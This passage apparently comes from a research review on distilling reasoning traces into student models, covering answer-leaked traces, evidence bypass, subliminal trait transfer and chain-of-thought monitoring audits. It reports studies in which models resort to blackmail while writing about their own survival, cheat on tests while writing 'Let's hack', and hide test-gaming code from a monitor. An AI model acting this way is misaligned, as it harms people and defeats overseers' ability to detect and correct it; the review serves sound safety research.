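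Traces written with the answer in view tend to state it early. The answer appeared in the first fifth of 47 percent of them, compared with 27 percent of ordinary traces. Lee and colleagues split the 935 traces written with the answer in view into those that stated it in the first fifth and those that did not, and trained a student on each group. In one training run, the student trained on the early group scored 64.2 percent and the student trained on the late group scored 86.2 percent. To check whether the early group had worse problems to learn from, they also trained students on the ordinary traces for the same two sets of problems. Those students scored 94.0 and 94.8 percent, which rules out the choice of problems as the explanation. Over three runs, students trained on the early group scored 16.9 points lower than those trained on the late group, after correction for the problems.

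They then deleted the line in each early trace that first stated the answer, typically about 300 characters, or 1.4 percent of the trace. The student's score rose from 64.2 to 88.8 percent. The early group's score varied across three training runs, but the student trained on the edited traces still scored 17 points above the best of them, which reached 71.8 percent. Few experiments come this close to measuring how training on a single kind of step affects a student, and the effect of this step was strongly negative.

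The copying was modest. The model stated its eventual answer in the first fifth of 39 percent of its MATH-500 traces before training, and 49 percent after training on the traces written with the answer in view, a copying excess of 10 points. Some of this increase reflects longer traces, in which the first fifth covers more text. Yet this student gave no answer to 7.4 percent of the problems, compared with 0.4 percent for the student trained on ordinary traces, and it was 9.5 points less accurate on the problems both answered. How often a student reproduces a habit is evidently a poor measure of how much harm the habit does.

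A likely reason is that the model that wrote the traces had been given the answer, so stating it early did no harm. The student has to work the answer out, and if it copies the habit, it must guess first and then produce reasoning to support the guess. The pattern of mistakes fits this account. The student stated its answer early in 74 percent of its wrong traces and 45 percent of its right ones, although harder problems may have led to both early answers and mistakes. A student that copies this habit often gets the problem wrong, whereas the child who copies the useless bolt still gets the sticker, just a few seconds later.

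In these main experiments the model learned from its own traces, but the harm also occurred with other teachers. A Qwen3-8B student lost 14.8 points when trained on traces from an Nvidia Nemotron model and 10.2 points when trained on traces from a model in the Chinese GLM family. A smaller Qwen student lost 6.9 points on average, with results ranging from a 16.8-point loss to a negligible gain. Lee and colleagues found no clear loss on multiple-choice questions about knowledge and science. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student, which did not state answers earlier when given them, lost only 1.2 points from training on such traces.

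The finding matters because other methods also give the model the answer. Dai and colleagues did this to correct ChatGPT's wrong traces, and Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, did it to repair a student's failed attempts at questions about supplied documents. They also rewrote the student's successful attempts, removing irrelevant material and spelling out missing connections, and used the untrained student's responses to choose which version it would learn from. On 1,000 test questions from the benchmark that also supplied the training data, a student taught this way scored 58.4 percent, against 42.6 percent for one trained on its own unedited traces. On a different benchmark, the scores were 68.6 and 52.1 percent. Seeing the answer may do less harm here because the documents already contain the evidence, so the model has less to derive. Because the method makes many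 changes at once, the gain can't be credited to the removal of irrelevant steps.

In the same study, the result depended heavily on the choice of benchmark. The student trained on answers alone scored 56.2 percent on the first benchmark, much better than the student trained on unedited traces. On the second it scored 47.9 percent, worse than both that student and the model with no training. A researcher who looked only at the first benchmark would conclude that the student does better without reasoning.

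### Correcting the student's own attempts

In on-policy distillation, the student trains on its own text instead of the teacher's traces, but it can still learn the teacher's habits from the probabilities the teacher assigns to that text.

A teacher can also give high probability to most of a failed attempt. Suppose the student writes 17 × 24 = 398 in the pencil problem. A competent teacher gives the wrong digits a very low probability, so training will strongly discourage them. But the student's next sentence, "So the school buys 398 pencils", follows from the error, and the teacher may well give it a high probability. The probability of a step depends on the text before it, so a high value can't by itself show that the step helps the student reach the right answer. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* reports very weak correlations, which are another reason to interpret the teacher's probabilities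 cautiously.

Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *CausalOPD*, try to deal with this by finding the first wrong step. They trained Qwen3-8B students to diagnose faults in ventilation systems, to diagnose respiratory illness and to judge cases of insider trading. Each student first learned from the traces of a much larger Qwen model, then wrote its own. The teacher compared each step with a set of rules for the field and marked the earliest one that contradicted them. Training kept everything before that step and used reinforcement learning on the rest. These are averages over the three fields:

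| Training method | Every step valid | Correct conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's traces | 52.6% | 68.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the student's attempts, corrected by the teacher | 59.7% | 72.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on the whole trace | 64.4% | 77.1% |
| Reinforcement learning from the first wrong step | 83.2% | 88.6% |

The last method also reduced the share of correct conclusions that rested on faulty reasoning, from 19.1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning to 4.4 percent. When Zhang and colleagues began the correction at a random step, they got only 41 percent of the benefit of beginning at the first wrong step. Beginning at the first wrong step directly addresses the problem of credit assignment, at least for errors.

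The method in the second row of the table also starts from the student's attempts but improves on ordinary fine-tuning by much less, so having the student write its own traces was not enough to produce this advantage. The teacher also judged the steps using written rules, which few fields have ready to use. When it had to judge without them, the share of fully valid traces fell to 60.7 percent.

The method also does not guard against unneeded steps. A step counts as wrong only if it contradicts a rule, so a true but irrelevant remark passes the check. The students also wrote in a fixed format with separate fields for evidence, rules and decisions, which left little room for hesitation or repeated checks. Supervising the first wrong step therefore helps with invalid reasoning, but no on-policy method has yet been shown to help with overimitation.

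### Which steps matter, and the problem of length

A fair test of the training effect keeps the amount of training text constant, and most of these studies include some control of this kind:

| Study | Control for the amount of text | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | A baseline repeats ordinary examples to match the volume of data | Repeated examples add nothing new |
| Guo and colleagues | Random deletion of the same number of tokens | Whether the student should write the deleted text |
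| Chen and colleagues | First half against second half | The second half lacks the problem |
| Lù and Reddy | None | How much of the loss comes from having less text |
| Lee and colleagues | Ordinary traces cut to the length of those written with the answer in view | Which of the lost steps were idle |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same number of trained tokens in the second row of their results | The effect of steps that are valid but unneeded |

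None of these studies replaces a teacher's idle steps with neutral text of the same length, which would directly measure the effect of training on those steps. Lee and colleagues deleted a single line, which changed the length so little that a length control is hardly needed, but that line was harmful, not idle. The iGSM experiments compared traces with and without unneeded quantities but did not control for length, and whether the extra quantities helped depended on how long the problem was.

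Even so, the results suggest that a step's position relative to the answer matters a good deal. The control in Lee and colleagues' study removed about 5,800 characters per trace on average and kept the correct answer. A typical ordinary trace first stated the answer after about 12,000 characters, and a typical cut came at about 18,000, so much of the removed text must have come after the answer. The student trained on the cut traces scored 95.0 percent, practically the same as with uncut traces, but the uncut traces had not improved its score either. With the GLM teacher, the same kind of cut lowered the score from 93.0 to 90.9 percent. In the web-agent study, cuts that fell before the conclusion eliminated the benefit of training.

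Checks that come after the answer are therefore the best candidates for useless steps that students copy. Chen and colleagues could test this by training another student on complete sequences from half of the problems, which would give it about as many tokens as a student trained on the first half of every sequence. If it did worse, the later steps would be less useful for training than the opening steps of additional problems. If it did better, the late checks would be more useful than people usually assume.

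## What a distilled model's trace can show an auditor

An auditor may read a distilled model's traces to check whether a particular answer is sound, or whether the model tends to do things its developers would object to. Copied steps can mislead the auditor in both cases. For example, a student may have learned to write "let me check" without redoing the calculation, which gives false reassurance, or to write "wait, that can't be right" wherever its teacher tended to, which can raise a false alarm about a sound answer. No study appears to have measured how often copying causes either error, so we can only infer how much these errors matter for distilled models.

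### Reassuring checks and alarming sentences

Suppose the student in the pencil problem answers 88 percent of problems correctly and its checks only repeat the product it already has. It writes a check in 80 percent of its correct traces and 75 percent of its incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 704 correct ones and 90 incorrect ones would include a check, so an answer with a check is correct 88.7 percent of the time. The presence of a check therefore gives the auditor almost no evidence that the answer is correct, even though it looks like independent verification.

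These figures are invented, but Zhao and colleagues did find that models sometimes ignore a correct check in their own traces. People also seem to trust traces too much. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of users who could not verify an answer themselves. They trusted the answer more when they saw the trace or a summary of it, whether or not the answer was right.

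The best evidence on false alarms comes from a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail a man over an affair. Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models, and regenerated the text from each sentence 100 times. Some traces contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The models stopped returning to this idea after only one to four rounds of resampling. Removing such statements barely changed what the models did, with an effect of 0.001 to 0.003 on a scale like the one Bogdan and colleagues used for single sentences, where 0 means no change. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

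An auditor alarmed by a model's sentences about its own survival would have been right that the model resorts to blackmail, since the team chose only traces that ended in it, but wrong about the reason. A developer who trained the model to stop mentioning its survival might therefore not affect the blackmail. None of the four models is one of DeepSeek's student models, and the experiment doesn't show where the models learned to write such sentences.

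### Tracing a sentence to its origin

If auditors knew which sentences a student had taken from its teacher, they could treat those with more caution. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, developed a method for this. They have the distilled student solve new problems, split its responses into sentences, and feed the text to three models: the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. For a sentence of n tokens, each model's probability is the geometric mean

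p = exp[(1/n) Σₖ log pₖ]

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to the k-th token after everything before it. Call the three results p_T, p_S and p_D, in the order above. The method then applies these rules in turn:

1. If no two of the three probabilities differ by more than 0.1, the sentence is shared.
2. If p_T exceeds p_S by more than a threshold β, it is a teacher sentence.
3. If p_S exceeds p_T by more than β, it is a student sentence.
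4. Otherwise it is boosted, meaning that teacher and untrained student rate it about equally but distillation changed its probability, usually upwards.

The value 0.1 comes from ten annotators, who judged which differences were negligible. Liu and colleagues chose β separately for each model and test, between 0.1 and 0.2, so that the categories overlapped as little as possible. With β at 0.15 and invented probabilities, the sentences of the pencil problem might come out like this:

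| Sentence | p_T | p_S | p_D | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24 = 408 pencils. | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.93 | Shared |
| 17 + 9 = 26 boxes altogether. | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Teacher |
| Let me check. | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.85 | Boosted |
| The answer is 408. | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Student |

The team applied the method to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, a later 8-billion-parameter student of an updated R1, and LIMO-v2, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 800 examples from several teachers. The problems came from AIME 2024 and GPQA. On average, more than 70 percent of the sentences at each position in the response were teacher or boosted sentences. The effects of distillation therefore carry over to problems the student did not train on. Teacher sentences were especially common near the beginning, where the models analysed the question and planned.

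Part of the hesitation seems to be behavior that the students already had and that distillation strengthened. Student sentences included some checking and changes of approach, and boosted sentences included more.

The method may mislabel sentences in either direction. In the 7-billion-parameter student, it labeled nearly every sentence as a teacher sentence soon after about 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the starting checkpoint, which handles only about 4,000 tokens of text. Past that point, the untrained student may give a low probability to any sentence, including one it would have written in a shorter response. The method could also label a copied habit as shared or boosted, because the untrained student scores each sentence after a long stretch of text in the distilled model's style, and language models tend to continue the style they are given. For example, it may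 rate a tenth "wait" as likely because the text already contains nine.

An auditor can't tell what a sentence does from its label, even when the label is correct. In both DeepSeek students, teacher sentences were more common in correct responses than in incorrect ones. This could be because correct responses come mostly from easier problems, and the team did not test whether removing any sentences lowered accuracy. In mathematics, teacher sentences were mostly calculations, with checks the next most common type, so the category includes both steps that a solution needs and steps it may not need.

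Liu and colleagues also used the method to choose training data. For each problem, they picked the response with the most teacher sentences, which raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 2.5 points over a random choice. So the teacher sentences may well be useful as a group, although choosing by their number also favours longer responses.

An auditor could also use the method to identify a model's teacher. For a student that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, the share of teacher sentences was lower when the team substituted gpt-oss-120b as the supposed teacher. Comparing teachers this way requires probabilities from every candidate, which companies with closed models often don't release.

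### Right answers that do not depend on the document

A student can discuss a document in its response and still take its answer from memory. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, tested for this with questions about scientific papers. They changed one fact in each paper so that a different answer became correct, updated any other mention of that fact, and left the rest unchanged. If a model answered correctly from the original paper and gives the same answer after the change, they call this evidence bypass.

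The student was a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters and the teacher a Qwen3 model with 30 billion. All figures are percentages:

| Training | Correct, original paper | Correct, edited paper | Evidence bypass | Claims the paper supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 69.8 |
| Answers alone | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 67.5 |
| Teacher's traces | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 64.2 |
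| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| The same, with paired papers | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 65.4 |

On-policy distillation made the student more accurate on the original papers but less responsive to their content. The bypass rate is calculated only over the questions each model first got right, so the rates cover slightly different sets of questions. As a share of all questions, bypass still rose from about 10 to 19 percent. Supervised fine-tuning on traces had the same effect to a lesser degree.

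The likely cause is that each training question came with only one version of the paper, so a student that reads the answer and a student that already prefers it do equally well in training. The results fit this explanation. Distillation added about 5 points of bypass on questions where the untrained student, without seeing the paper, had the weakest preference for the original answer, and about 20 points where that preference was strongest.

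Training on pairs of papers that support different answers to the same question undid much of the damage, but bypass remained higher than before any training. Showing the teacher the passage that contains the answer worked better, lowering bypass to 14.8 percent and raising accuracy on the original papers to 60.6 percent. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that traces written with the answer in view did harm. Here the teacher scored the student's own text, and the student could also read the passage that served as evidence.

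An auditor who looked only at accuracy would conclude that distillation had improved this student. An auditor who compared each claim with the paper would notice some of the problem, because the share of supported claims fell by nearly 13 points. The students wrote at most 768 tokens, far fewer than DeepSeek's students typically write. Xu and colleagues measured whether answers followed the evidence, but not whether the traces were faithful. Longer traces might help a student use a document, or they might give it more room to justify the answer it would have given without the document.

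### Traits that leave no sign in the text

A student can also acquire a trait that neither the training data nor its traces mention. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed anything that referred to the trait. Students trained on these numbers chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). A tendency towards harmful behaviour also passed through numbers, and traits passed through computer code and mathematical reasoning traces as well.

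Gisler and colleagues had teacher models paraphrase given sentences, and used a second model to discard any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A teacher with a preference for dolphins raised its student's preference for them by 19 points compared with a neutral teacher. The effect was 18 points even when the sentences described dolphins as vicious or ugly. It was much smaller for two of the other four animals, and for owls it was not statistically significant.

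This suggests that reading the training traces cannot rule out such a trait, but the effect depends on the models used. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found a large effect in a Qwen model, a smaller one in a Gemma model and almost none in a Ministral model. For some animals, training on numbers from a teacher that favored the animal made the student favor it less. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports much weaker transfer when teacher and student are different models.

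The effect also depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that it appeared with low-rank adaptation but disappeared when training changed all of a model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction given at the start of a conversation. One Qwen student named wolves in 50 percent of its responses with the prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent with an empty prompt. The untrained model named them in 9 percent.

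DeepSeek's students started from different models than their teacher, so their risk of this kind of transfer was probably low. The risk is higher when a company trains a model on traces from another copy of the same model, particularly with low-rank adaptation. In that case, it would be worthwhile to test the model with several system prompts, since a trait may appear under one and not another.

An auditor may be able to find hidden traits in the student's parameters that the text does not reveal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes work that exposed a hidden trait by comparing a model's internal activity before and after training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies such traits from the change in the student's parameters, without access to the training data. Both comparisons require the starting checkpoint.

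### The dispute over monitoring traces

Some researchers nevertheless want developers to rely on traces as one safeguard among several. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, propose that an automated monitor read a model's trace and flag signs of misconduct. When models cheat on a task or manipulate data, their traces often show it openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

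Korbak and colleagues base their main argument on how language models compute. A model passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, and the result of a late layer can reach an early one only through a token the model writes. A long enough chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. On easier tasks, a model may have only a propensity to think out loud, which is less dependable.

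They also describe monitoring as fragile. Larger-scale reinforcement learning could make traces drift from readable language. Training that rewards a trace for its style or brevity could make it a poorer guide to how the model reached its decision. New kinds of model might reason without text. And a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence that a model is safe when the task didn't require written reasoning.

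Guan and colleagues (2025) measured monitorability. According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), they define it as whether a monitor can detect a specified behaviour from the trace. A trace can meet this definition without fully explaining how the model reached its answer. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes their three kinds of test. The first changes the input and checks whether the monitor can find the influence of the change in the trace. The second checks whether the trace contains the steps the task requires, and the third whether the trace predicts some property of the response.

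Kambhampati and colleagues think people should stop looking for meaning in traces. They point out that training usually rewards only the answer, so the trace can contain anything that helps produce it. Their evidence includes the maze experiments of Valmeekam and colleagues. They add that people rated R1's long traces the hardest to interpret, even though student models learned more from them than from tidier ones. They recommend verifying the solution itself and training models to write whatever improves accuracy, even if it no longer resembles language.

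The two groups agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Kambhampati and colleagues object mainly to using a plausible trace to justify trusting an answer, and Korbak and colleagues also warn against taking a clean trace as proof of safety. A trace containing "Let's hack" before a model tampers with a test is useful to a monitor even if half of the other sentences do nothing. The groups disagree mainly about whether developers should give up some performance to keep traces readable.

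Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, found that shortening traces may reduce monitorability moderately. They trained gpt-oss-120b to write shorter traces, and its monitorability on GPQA fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4, as judged by another model. Further training recovered 56 percent of the loss while keeping 80 percent of the reduction in tokens.

### Do hard tasks force a student to show its reasoning?

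The argument from necessity probably applies to more tasks for a small student than for its teacher. A smaller model usually has fewer layers, so it needs to write out its steps on easier tasks. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' study, the distilled models depended heavily on their traces for questions that other models could answer directly. But the argument shows only that some of the text matters, and a student trained on R1's traces writes long ones, so much of the text could still be unnecessary.

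On easy problems, a distilled student may write a long trace only because it learned to write long ones. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a model trained on search traces for complicated mazes. When they gave it an empty grid, which needed only a short search, it often wrote extremely long traces and sometimes reached its length limit.

Korbak and colleagues worry about training that shapes the trace directly. They have other methods in mind, but supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's traces does this too. A student's tendency to write out its reasoning is therefore partly a copy of how its teacher wrote, which also makes it less informative than the same tendency in a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. This is an inference from how the training works, and nobody seems to have compared the monitorability of teachers and their students.

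A quantity that Anwar and colleagues use in training shows what is missing on easy problems. For a problem x, they sample n traces z₁, …, zₙ and calculate how much a given trace z says about the output o that followed it:

r = (1/|o|) [log p(o | x, z) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(o | x, zₖ))]

where |o| is the number of tokens in the output. Suppose the student answers 408 with probability 0.99 after every trace it writes for the pencil problem. The two terms are then equal and r is zero, so no trace tells the auditor anything about the answer that the problem didn't already. On a harder problem, half the traces might lead to a certain one-token answer with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. A trace of the first kind followed by that answer then scores log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59.

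A long trace can still give a monitor little useful information. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites Guan and colleagues' finding that longer traces are generally easier to monitor, but Anwar and colleagues tested length separately. They used a Qwen model that had learned to write code that passed visible tests but failed hidden ones, and to conceal this from a monitor. At first the monitor caught 1.4 percent of the cheating. It caught 37.4 percent after training that made traces more informative about the output, but only 3.9 percent after training that rewarded longer traces, although both kinds of training produced traces of nearly the same average length. This model had learned to hide something, which ordinary students have not, but a student that pads its traces with its teacher's habits could also make them long but uninformative.

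The case for monitoring therefore holds for a distilled student on problems it cannot solve without writing out its reasoning. On other problems, a monitor may still catch an open admission, but a trace with no warning signs is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### An audit in five tests

An auditor should first run the undistilled student on the same problems to see which habits came with distillation. The comparison should include behaviour unrelated to reasoning. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned counterparts, scoring only their final responses. In the distilled models, a safety score based on requests for harmful material fell from 80 to 20 percent, which a mathematics benchmark would not have revealed. The starting checkpoint may be unavailable, and a related instruction-tuned model is only a rough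 substitute. A small copying excess also does not prove that a model is safe, because the habit of stating the answer early spread only modestly in Lee and colleagues' study but did great harm.

The next test is to measure step effects separately for checks, doubts, plans and calculations. An audit of conduct would measure how often the model takes the harmful action, not how often it answers correctly. The replacement sentences should come from the model itself. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect, while sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced in that context sometimes eliminated the blackmail. Resampling once is often not enough, because a model usually replaces a doubt with another doubt and a calculation with another calculation, as Bogdan and colleagues report. The test can miss influences spread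 thinly over many sentences, like the professor's hint in Macar's earlier experiment. It can also miss anything the model computes without writing it down, and the value of checks in traces that contain no mistakes.

An auditor can change the question or the evidence to test whether the answer depends on the information the trace cites. The auditor can alter a fact so that the correct answer changes, as Xu and colleagues did, or ask about a different quantity, as in the iGSM experiments. It also helps to change a detail that should make no difference, such as the name on a job application, because Macar and colleagues note that models' biases about ethnicity and gender hardly ever appear in their traces. The auditor should include questions where the student already favours one answer without the document, because distillation weakened the use of evidence most on these questions. Even if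 the student's answer changes with the document, it may be based directly on the document and not on the trace. The test also detects only the influences the auditor thought to vary.

Testing a student on problems harder than those in its training can expose traces that look right only when the work is easy. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found that 31.6 percent of correct answers on the hardest problems came with invalid traces. This test needs problems whose steps a program or an expert can verify. A student may fail because it lacks ability, so failure may be little evidence about copying. Success can also mislead, because a student may need its checks on hard problems but write the same checks needlessly on easy everyday ones.

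Finally, the auditor should find out which model wrote the training traces, whether it was given the answers first, which traces the developers discarded, and whether they shortened the rest. If teacher and student began as the same model, the auditor should also test the teacher for unwanted traits, as Gisler and colleagues suggest, because a trait can pass through traces that look harmless. Records of how traces were made are often incomplete, and tests of the teacher may miss a trait that appears only under a particular system prompt.
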